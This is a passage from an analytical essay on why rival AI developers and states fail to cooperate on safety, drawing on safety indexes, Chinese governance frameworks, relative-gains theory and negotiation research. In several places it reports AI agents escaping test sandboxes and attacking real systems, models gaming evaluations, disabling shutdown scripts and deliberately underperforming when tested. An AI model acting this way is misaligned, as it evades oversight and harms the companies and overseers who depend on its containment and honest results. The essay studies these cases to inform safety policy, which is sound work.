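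Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the exact percentages. Researchers can test parts of the worry, such as whether a model hides its abilities from testers or breaks out of an isolated environment. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can break out and attack a real company. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The incident makes that risk easier to take seriously, but a break-in at one company falls far short of a permanent loss of control.

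Doubts about extinction from AI do not justify ignoring its other risks. The misconception Askell and colleagues describe concerns all safety and security risks, including biased decisions, cyberattacks and faulty products. A developer that agrees with Xing could reasonably worry less about AI-made plagues, but would still have to make sure its agents do not break into other companies' systems.

### What developers do

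The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, allows a rough comparison of companies' conduct. Its risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders. Its existential safety grade covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of very advanced AI.

| Developer | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
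| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | F | F |
| xAI | United States | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

The three leading American companies do better than any Chinese company, but xAI scores below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall. The two Chinese companies get a C− for current harms, such as unsafe answers and poor protection of users' privacy, while Meta gets a D− and xAI an F. No company gets higher than a D+ for existential safety.

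The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its reviewers relied on public documents and a questionnaire, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. An F for risk assessment could therefore mean that a company does not test for severe dangers, or that it does and keeps the results private. Rivals cannot tell which is true either, so secret testing does little to build trust.

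None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The reviewers thought the companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. They called it "complete passivity" to leave everything about highly advanced AI to government guidance.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China that included setting up safety teams, testing their models and being more open about their work. This makes it less likely that these companies deny the risks outright, since a company that saw no danger would have little reason to promise such tests. But the commitments are voluntary, and the missing frameworks suggest that signing has not yet led to much openness about severe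 risks.

A few Chinese developers do publish relevant results. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba Cloud discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to pursue unintended aims. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published tests of whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or deceive the people overseeing them. The laboratory also trains models, but as a research institute it faces less commercial pressure than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

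Outside tests, which do not depend on what a company chooses to publish, now give Chinese developers evidence that loss of control is not just an American problem. In Gray Swan's tests from December 2026, open models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that most often exploited loopholes to get a good score, iAfrica reports. So were some American models, including xAI's Grok 4.7, which did it 50.9% of the time. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

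American companies also fall short of what they say. The Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or stance on legislation. It advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before that use becomes widespread. Anthropic has the best grades, but its revised scaling policy weakened its promise to pause. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, although Musk thinks a catastrophe is quite likely.

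### What the Chinese authorities tell developers

Chinese developers' own government has raised these dangers. The first version of its AI safety framework, in 2024, warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that AI could first make a sudden leap in intelligence.

The latest version is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, a standards body. The committee prepared it under the guidance of China's internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies. The government presented it on 14 September 2026 at a cybersecurity event in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

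The preface warns that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads. The framework also warns that models may take permissions and resources without authorisation, hide their real abilities or deceive their testers. It cites industry reports in which some models disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and some deliberately did badly on tests once they had worked out that they were being tested. Others broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their scores, much as OpenAI's agents did in July.

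But this guidance is not law, so it does not oblige DeepSeek or Moonshot to test for deception or publish what they find. It calls innovation and development the top priority, and says China should study common rules for catastrophic risks, which suggests that such rules are not ready yet. Its idea of AI safety also includes the danger that foreign export controls will cut off China's chip supply.

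Other Chinese rules are more demanding. A policy from May 2026 requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping agents that misbehave, and the authorities are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. jacquesthibs notes that some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

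### How well the charge fits

The leading developers in the United States no longer talk as if AI risks can be ignored. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind admit that AI could cause a catastrophe and test for some of the dangers, but they seem to do less than their own warnings call for. Musk's estimate of the risk is as high as Amodei's, but his company, xAI, does far less about it. Telling either man that AI is dangerous would not change much. Smaller companies, and managers whose views nobody has surveyed, may still underestimate the risk.

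The Chinese government, which has described loss of control in increasing detail since 2024, does not think AI risks can be ignored. Some Chinese companies are more likely to think so, judging by how little they publish about severe risks. But their silence could come from denial, from confidence that the risk is small or from a habit of leaving such matters to the state. The reviewers' remarks point most clearly to the last explanation. Developers with that habit would benefit from knowing that the government has not yet solved the problem for them, since Framework 3.0 names dangers without requiring companies to test for them.

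Of the nine companies in the Index, Mistral, a European company, comes closest to denying AI risks outright. According to the Future of Life Institute, its leaders consistently play down the risks of the most advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them altogether.

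## When is it reasonable to worry about a rival's gains?

A developer that takes AI risks seriously may still turn down a safety agreement because its rival would gain more from it. Suppose a shared testing standard would save an American company $1 billion and a Chinese one $2 billion. The American company would be better off, but its rival would gain $1 billion more, so it may refuse if it cares about relative gains.

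Askell and colleagues object only to an "unwarranted" focus on relative gains. Scholars of international relations have debated since the 1980s when states have good reason to focus on them, and much of that debate also applies to companies.

### The dispute in international relations

No world government protects states from each other or enforces their agreements, a condition that scholars call anarchy. In the 1980s, neoliberal institutionalists argued that international institutions could help states cooperate anyway. They often described the problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each state wants the best result for itself, whatever the other gets.

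Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), replied that his opponents had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. A state that can rely only on itself must consider how its partner will use the gains from a deal. According to Knowt's study notes, *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, it may turn down a profitable agreement if the partner gains much more and could later convert the difference into military or bargaining power. Kenneth Waltz, another realist, had made a similar point in 1979. An Open University course quotes him as saying that even large gains for both sides will not bring states to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

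Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that worry about a rival's gains hinders cooperation when there are only two states, but found that it matters much less when there are more. To see one reason, suppose that a deal would earn a company 6 and its partner 8. If the partner is its only rival, the company falls behind by 2. If it also has eight other rivals, which get nothing from the deal, it falls 2 behind its partner but moves 6 ahead of the other eight. And if it refuses, its partner can offer the deal to one of them.

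Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) shifted attention from what states want to the constraints they face. In his model, states worry more or less about relative gains as those constraints change. One constraint is how much they would lose by fighting. E-IR, a website on international relations, explains that cooperation is difficult when states would lose little in a war, but feasible when they would lose enough to deter both sides. Belgium can let the Netherlands gain more from a trade deal because it does not expect a Dutch invasion.

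Grieco, Powell and Snidal do not settle their differences in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell leaves out other reasons to watch a rival's gains. Snidal answers with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, which does not rely on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

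### How much concern can cooperation survive?

A simple payoff table cannot settle whether states should care about relative gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes that liberals cannot use such a table to dismiss a realist who converts its absolute payoffs into relative ones. The table can still show what follows if states do care about relative gains.

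In the earlier example, two developers each got *a* if both cooperated and *d* if both defected. If only one cooperated, it got *b* and the defector got *c*. Suppose a developer subtracts *k* times its rival's payoff from its own. If *k* is 0.1, it would give up 1 unit to stop its rival from gaining 10.

If both cooperate, the developer values the outcome at a − k·a. If it defects while its rival cooperates, it values the outcome at c − k·b. It therefore does better by cooperating with a cooperative rival only if

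k < (a−c) / (a−b)

The threshold for k is the developer's loss from defecting divided by its rival's loss. When the loss from an accident is x = 2.5, defecting lowers the developer's payoff from 6 to 5.5 and its rival's from 6 to −2.5. The developer loses 0.5 and its rival loses 8.5, so defecting is worthwhile for the developer if k is above 0.5/8.5 = 1/17, or about 6%.

| Accident cost x | Developer's loss from defecting | Rival's loss | k must be below |
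|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 1/17 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 8 | 16 | 1/2 |

A small concern with relative gains can therefore undo cooperation when the shared danger is modest. Cooperation can survive a stronger concern when the danger is larger, because a developer that cuts corners also hurts itself more. The limit on this concern in the example is (x−2)/(x+6), which approaches 1 as accidents get worse but never reaches it. A developer with k=1 cares only about the margin between itself and its rival, so the risk of an accident that hurts both equally, however severe, gives it no reason to cooperate.

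Even below these limits, a developer that worries about its rival's gains needs more trust to cooperate. At x=2.5, a developer with k=0 cooperates if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will cooperate. With k=0.03, it has to be about 75% sure. At x=4, a developer with k=0 cooperates whatever its rival does, but once k passes 1/9, it cooperates only if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

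Repeated interaction helps developers cooperate, but worrying about a rival's gains weakens this effect too. When x = 1, developers that permanently stop cooperating after a betrayal can sustain cooperation if they give the next round at least 1/6 as much weight as the current one. If they also worry about a rival's gains, with k = 0.2, they must give the next round at least 3/8 as much weight.

Snidal found that relative gains matter much less if the game is not already a prisoner's dilemma. The example fits this finding at x=10, where cooperation can still hold when k is almost one half. At x=2.5 the game is a stag hunt, but any k above 1/17 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating was only slightly better to begin with.

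According to Knowt, Grieco's own formula subtracts k times the gap between the two payoffs, so a state does not mind its partner's gains if its own are just as large. The formula leads to the same choices but puts k on a different scale, with limits of 1/16 and 1/4 instead of 1/17 and 1/5.

### Companies and countries

A company that wants only profit has no reason to mind a rival's gain in itself. If a rival wins over some of the company's customers, the company loses revenue, but its payoff already includes that loss. Subtracting more for the rival's larger market share would count the same loss twice.

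A company does have reason to worry if its rival can use a gain against it later. A richer rival can hire away the company's best researchers or buy more computing power for its next model, and investors may move their money to whichever company they expect to win. A comparison that covers only the next release omits these later losses, and a small k roughly accounts for them. Powell's argument, applied to business, is that the company worries about its rival's gains because of its circumstances and not out of envy.

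A rival's gains do not always last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that talented staff still move between leading companies and countries, and that many advanced models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Both make it harder for one company to turn an advance into a permanent advantage.

Countries have more to fear from a rival's gains because a stronger rival may use force. If AGI could do most human work, the country that controlled it might grow much faster than others and use its wealth and technology to build a stronger military. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) shows how this fear can reinforce itself. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can agree to limit their arms only as long as neither prefers war. When one state arms to deter an attack, the expense makes peace less valuable to it, which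 makes war more attractive by comparison and gives the other state more reason to arm.

Snidal's result also suggests that AI companies have less reason than the United States and China to worry about any one rival's gains. At least nine companies train advanced models, while the two countries are closer to the two-party case, in which concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most.

Each additional company makes the others' gains less alarming, but it is also one more that might cut corners on safety. Roussel and colleagues expect, based on the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that additional competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

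Companies can also adopt their government's worries. A developer with little commercial reason to fear a Chinese competitor may still refuse to help it with safety because the developer's government sees Chinese AI as a military threat.

### Does it matter how close the rivals are?

Donald Trump says that the United States is "leading China, and all others". It is hard to judge how much that lead is worth. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. The two countries may therefore disagree about who is ahead and by how much.

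The gap can also shrink without any breakthrough in China. A follower can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation, or steal the leading model. US policy can also narrow the gap. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Close competition makes cutting corners more tempting, and the model by Roussel and colleagues can be used to check by how much. It combines computing power, research progress and the size of each economy into a single capability gap, which determines each state's chance of winning. The first row of the table repeats the thresholds given earlier for two equal states, and the other rows apply the same winner-takes-all assumptions to unequal ones. The last four columns give the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value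 of winning safely.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Both race | Depends on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

If one state has a clear lead, both are certain to pause once the cost passes 3.6, because the leader will pause even if the follower does not. If the states are equal, the threshold is 8.9.

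But a large lead can make a pause harder to sustain. Equal states can sustain one at a cost of 1.6 if they trust each other, while a state that is far behind will not join until the cost passes 3.6. It is likely to lose if both pause, but racing gives it a chance to overtake. When the gap is large, the main problem is therefore the follower's temptation to race, whereas a pause between close rivals depends on trust.

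### The case for staying ahead

Supporters of a race think that a lead in AI will be worth far more than an ordinary advantage in trade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this view:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, which means that it could dominate everyone else.
- A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
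- Some other country is already racing, or is likely to.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a blunter warning: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". It argues that China sees AI as a tool for controlling its population. The US government's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

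Leaders of AI companies have made similar arguments. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

If the four assumptions are right, a large k is reasonable, because a country that could dominate the others would also decide how much of their own gains they kept. The fear of an authoritarian victory also has some basis. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, concede that superintelligence might help a dictatorship last indefinitely, because it would make coercion and manipulation much easier.

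Supporters also doubt that restraint would work. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban in October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited Wu's plan as a reason to reject it. He wrote that pausing alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report.

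Some supporters of racing see the risk of losing control of AI as another reason to race. Aschenbrenner argues that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that is well ahead could spend part of its lead on safety at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Supporters can also argue that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, and that these models could do some of the research. If so, slower progress would also slow safety work.

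### The case that racing defeats itself

Critics reply that if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, the other side would have a strong reason to stop its development by force. Katzke and Futerman therefore list war between great powers as one of three dangers of a race, along with loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy in the country that wins. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* compares the race to superintelligence with the nuclear arms race. The atomic bomb gave the United States great influence, but during the Cuban Missile Crisis President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

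Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would start a war to prevent a rival from building superintelligence. Governments may dismiss the technology as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so an attack would be extremely risky. They think war would be more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

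Racing also leaves less time for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a race that doubles the speed of development, which would give researchers half as long to study each generation of models before the next one. Much safety research also consists of tests meant to show when a model is too dangerous to build or release, and these are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

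Making AI reliably do what its owners want would directly address only one of the five routes to catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The other four are misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. These call for laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which take time.

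Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then pressure or disarm China without unacceptable harm. The plan also assumes that the winner would use its lead to work on safety, although they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be under proper control. They add that a monopoly could tempt leaders in Washington to become dictators themselves.

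These objections weaken the case for racing, but they do not make cooperation the obvious choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also lower the payoff for racing alone, given earlier as 4, to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. Each country also gets 3 if both hold back, so a country that is certain its rival will hold back does equally well by racing or holding back. But if the rival races, a country still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for a country that has any doubt about its rival or cares at all about relative gains.

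They warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, and add that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would make racing less attractive than these payoffs suggest. The payoffs also leave out two of their arguments for restraint: racing makes a rival more likely to race, and cooperation could bring further benefits, such as joint work on safety techniques. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

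The four academic works against racing are also not fully independent of one another, since Leonard Dung is an author of all but *The Manhattan Trap*. They rely mainly on theory, and none can cite a past race for a technology that might escape its makers' control.

### What the disagreement depends on

Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how decisive a lead would be and how likely people are to lose control of the AI.

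Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead in AI would be decisive. A country might need AI fifteen levels better than its rival's, and it would have to keep that lead while others copied, stole or sabotaged its work. They argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. Military power also depends on having many weapons, such as drones, which a better model cannot supply by itself.

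Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, even against superintelligence. If he is right, nuclear weapons would still protect the country that came second, and it would have less reason to worry about its rival's gains.

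In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause is much easier to reach when coming second is worth something. If the loser of a safe race between equal states gets nothing, a pause becomes possible when a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and certain at 8.9 times. If the loser gets 30% of what the winner gets, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubts about whether anyone can build superintelligence help even more. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, even when the loser gets nothing.

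The likelihood of losing control is just as uncertain. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

A supporter and a critic of racing could disagree only because the supporter puts the risk of losing control at 1% and the critic puts it at 30%. But a high estimate does not always lead to restraint. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

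If AI improved itself very rapidly, a small lead would be more decisive, but people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes. A country gains no advantage over its rival from a system it can't control. Slower progress would be safer, but it would also give the rival more time to catch up. The case for racing is strongest if AI improves fast enough to put one country permanently ahead, yet remains easy to control.

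## Where do developers' interests really conflict?

A developer that cares only about its own gains may still refuse to cooperate if it assumes that whatever helps its rival must hurt it. Askell and colleagues call this assumption a mistake when interests conflict less than the developer thinks. Psychologists have studied a similar mistake in bargaining since the 1980s.

### What negotiation experiments found

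Suppose two companies are negotiating a shared testing standard. One cares most about how long the tests take, and the other about how much of the results becomes public. For each company, say getting its way is worth 10 points on its main issue and 4 on the other. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 + 2 = 7 points. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, each gets 10.

A negotiator who thinks one side can gain only what the other loses will not look for such a trade. Psychologists call this belief the fixed-sum error. They also describe an incompatibility error, assuming that the other side wants the opposite when both want the same thing. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) gives the example of a company that wants to train its employees to do more kinds of work. The employees want the training for job security, but they ask for less of it because they expect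 the company to refuse.

In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) looked for both errors in two studies. Most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Most of those who corrected this belief did so within the first few minutes, and they earned more than those who corrected it later. A substantial number never noticed when they and the other side wanted the same thing on an issue. The two errors appeared unrelated, so someone good at finding trades may still fight over an issue on which both sides agree.

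The fixed-sum error does not seem to depend on how researchers measure it. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie found it in people's numerical estimates, rating-scale answers and comments while thinking aloud. Accurate negotiators also earned more, but this is harder to interpret because a skilled negotiator may be better both at reading the other side and at bargaining.

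Bazerman illustrates the incompatibility error with Leigh Thompson's simulated negotiation over eight issues. Both sides had exactly the same preference on two of the issues, but 39% of the pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both wanted for at least one of those two. Those who did agree often thought they had beaten the other side.

Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, combined the results of 32 experiments and found that lose-lose agreements were widespread. They also report that people sometimes settle for a worse outcome even when they know their interests are compatible, so a mistaken belief cannot explain every bad agreement.

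In a 1990 study by Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger, which Bazerman describes, two groups of people judged the same proposal for reducing nuclear arms. In the group that knew it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union and 28% thought it favoured both sides equally. In the group that believed it came from President Reagan, 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union and 45% thought it favoured both equally.

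A treaty can help one side without hurting the other. The American congressman Floyd Spence overlooked this when he said of a nuclear treaty with the Soviets that "if it is in their best interests, it can't be in our best interest". Some suspicion was reasonable, since Gorbachev was unlikely to propose something that would hurt his own country.

### From the laboratory to companies and states

In these experiments the researchers set what each outcome is worth to each side, so they know exactly where interests coincide. Nobody has comparable values for Anthropic and DeepSeek. The experiments show that people often miss common ground, but not how much of it AI developers have.

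Companies may do better than the people in the laboratory because they negotiate in teams. *Team negotiation* reports two experiments in which teams found more trades and more compatible interests than people negotiating alone. Joint profit rose even when only one side was a team. Having more than two parties also seems to help. Across the three studies in *The “Fixed” Pie Perception and Strategy in Dyadic versus Multiparty Negotiations*, people were less inclined to think that one side's gain was another's loss when several parties negotiated than when two did. That is more encouraging for talks among several developers than for talks between the United States and China alone.

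High stakes can make the mistake worse. In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice compatible interests, and observers who had taken a side became less accurate as they grew more involved. Anger has a similar effect. Bazerman, Curhan and colleagues (2000), in *Negotiation*, cite research in which angry negotiators misjudged the other side's interests more often and achieved smaller joint gains. They add that researchers can ethically provoke only mild emotions in a laboratory, and these may differ in kind from the emotions in a real conflict.

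Most people in Thompson and Hastie's studies who corrected their mistake did so by talking to the other side. Developers that never negotiate with each other do not get that chance. Political negotiators can fail for reasons that have little to do with psychology. Martin (2016), who applies the research to politics, also considers how institutions discourage cooperation and reward conflict.

It is therefore plausible that rival developers overestimate how much their interests conflict. Finding out where they overestimate it requires looking at particular subjects.

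### Which safety work could rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess four areas of safety research. They ask what a country risks by working on each with a rival, and consider three kinds of risk:

- The work might advance AI capabilities. It could do so for everyone, which a country may not want if the capabilities are dangerous or if it hoped to have them to itself. It could also help a rival catch up.
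- The work might expose sensitive information. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks, for example, researchers may need to know where those networks are weak.
- The work might give a rival an opening to do harm. It could hide a backdoor, or secret way in, in software that both sides use.

They split the first risk in two and rate each area as follows:

| Area | Advances capabilities in general | Advances a rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
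|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

**Protocols** are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of what a safety framework should contain. They get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all parties already know. Countries can leave out any subject that involves national security. The main danger is that a country may push for standards that suit its own companies.

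**Verification** means checking that another party does what it promised, such as using no more computing power than it reported. Checking a claim about a model does not usually improve the model, and the parties can agree in advance on what they will check. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The ratings for the other two risks are slightly higher because inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a rival that helps design the checks might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people to find flaws in them.

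**Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks draw on specialist knowledge that a country may want to keep from its rival. Testers also try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can improve the product. For example, telling models to "think step by step" is useful in testing, and it also made them much better at many tasks. Sharing tests for false or biased answers is less sensitive.

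**Infrastructure** includes shared computers and software for safety research. It has the highest ratings because people can use it for many purposes. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, although other parties sharing the cluster might notice. Software for running tests, such as Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute, is less likely to reveal secrets.

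Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals best, but do not advise against work in the other two areas. No rating is higher than moderate, so rivals seem able to share a good deal of safety work without giving much away.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The researchers rated only the risks of cooperating, without weighing them against the benefits, and did so from a country's point of view. A company also has commercial secrets to protect. None of the four areas covers the training methods that make a model behave well, which are closer to what developers compete on.

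American and Chinese AI researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. But most American safety papers have no foreign author, and academics can collaborate for reasons that do not apply to companies.

### Does anyone gain from a rival's accident?

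Rivals clearly have a common interest in preventing accidents that harm everyone, since none of them gains. But a competitor may gain from a smaller accident, because a company whose chatbot gives customers bad advice can lose those customers to a rival.

The difference matters when a developer decides whether to share a safety method with its rival. For every unit of damage that an accident does to the rival, let *s* be the damage it does to the developer. If both suffer equally, s is 1, and if the developer gains from the accident, s is negative. Let *r* be how much the method would reduce the rival's expected damage, and *g* what the developer would lose because the rival now has the method too, for example in sales. Sharing is worthwhile if

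s·r > g

With r = 4 and g = 1, the developer should share the method if s is above 1/4. If accidents only drive the rival's customers away, it should keep the method to itself.

The value of s does not affect whether a developer takes care with its own models. In the earlier example, where each careless developer caused expected damage of x, taking care was better by x − 2 if the rival was careful and by x − 3 if it was not. Any harm the developer suffers from its rival's accidents is the same whether or not it takes care itself, so that harm cancels out of the comparison. But s does affect how much an agreement is worth. At x = 2.5, moving from both developers being careless to both being careful is worth 8 to a developer with s = 1 and 5.5 to one with s = 0.

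**Loss of control.** An AI that escapes its makers' control could spread across borders, so s is likely to be close to 1. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a country could share techniques that stop an AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, as long as the techniques lower the danger for everyone and reveal no important secrets. Hostility still matters when the danger is shared. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not deploy the technology unless it catches up.

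**Misuse by third parties.** Criminals in one country can use a model made in another, and their victims may be anywhere. The United States and China have agreed to work together against a similar problem, money laundering through cryptocurrency. The two governments' interests coincide less when a government wants the same ability as the criminals. Both may want to keep criminals from using AI to break into computer networks, while each wants its own intelligence service to be able to do it. A joint test of this ability could help both sides defend themselves, but it could also teach them how to attack.

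**Some safety methods also improve performance.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, can make the model both safer and more useful. A developer that shares a better version of this method also gives its rival a better product, which raises g. A safer model may also reach the market sooner. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can even increase the overall risk by encouraging faster deployment of immature systems.

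**Market access.** Common standards let a company sell the same product in several countries, so developers share an interest in having some standard. They may still disagree about which one, because the company whose methods become the standard has less to change. World trade rules require countries to use international standards instead of their own, to prevent favouritism. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors have used this requirement to justify imposing standards they had largely pushed through themselves on foreign companies in China. The researchers add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

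Foreign investment can benefit both sides and later create competitors. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998. In 2015, a team there introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI research around the world. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese AI company.

Developers' interests conflict over the release of open-weight models. A developer that releases one may gain users and prestige, while companies that charge for access lose customers to the free alternative. Both have reason to fear that criminals will remove the model's safeguards, and no one can recall the model once people have copied it. But a limit on open release would hurt the open developer much more than its rivals. The open developer may therefore suspect that a rival argues for safety to protect its sales, and it could be right even if the argument is sound.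 Standards for protecting models from theft create the same problem, because they are of little use to a company that gives its model away.

Developers' interests conflict most directly over chips. The United States designed its export controls to protect its advantage in AI by keeping the most advanced chips from China, so the American government gains from the shortage that holds Chinese developers back. American developers may not agree with every control, but they benefit when their competitors have less computing power.

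Some proposals would make access to chips part of a safety agreement. "Chips for Peace", which Hatz reviews, would have member states regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stay outside. A country that is behind may see this as a way to keep it behind. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, because it saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. They expect rivals to reject AI proposals for the same reason if those proposals lock in one country's lead.

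### How the United States shared nuclear safety technology

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Soviet Union was its main enemy and had nuclear weapons aimed at it, but an unauthorised Soviet explosion could have led to a nuclear war, so better locks on Soviet weapons would make Americans safer too.

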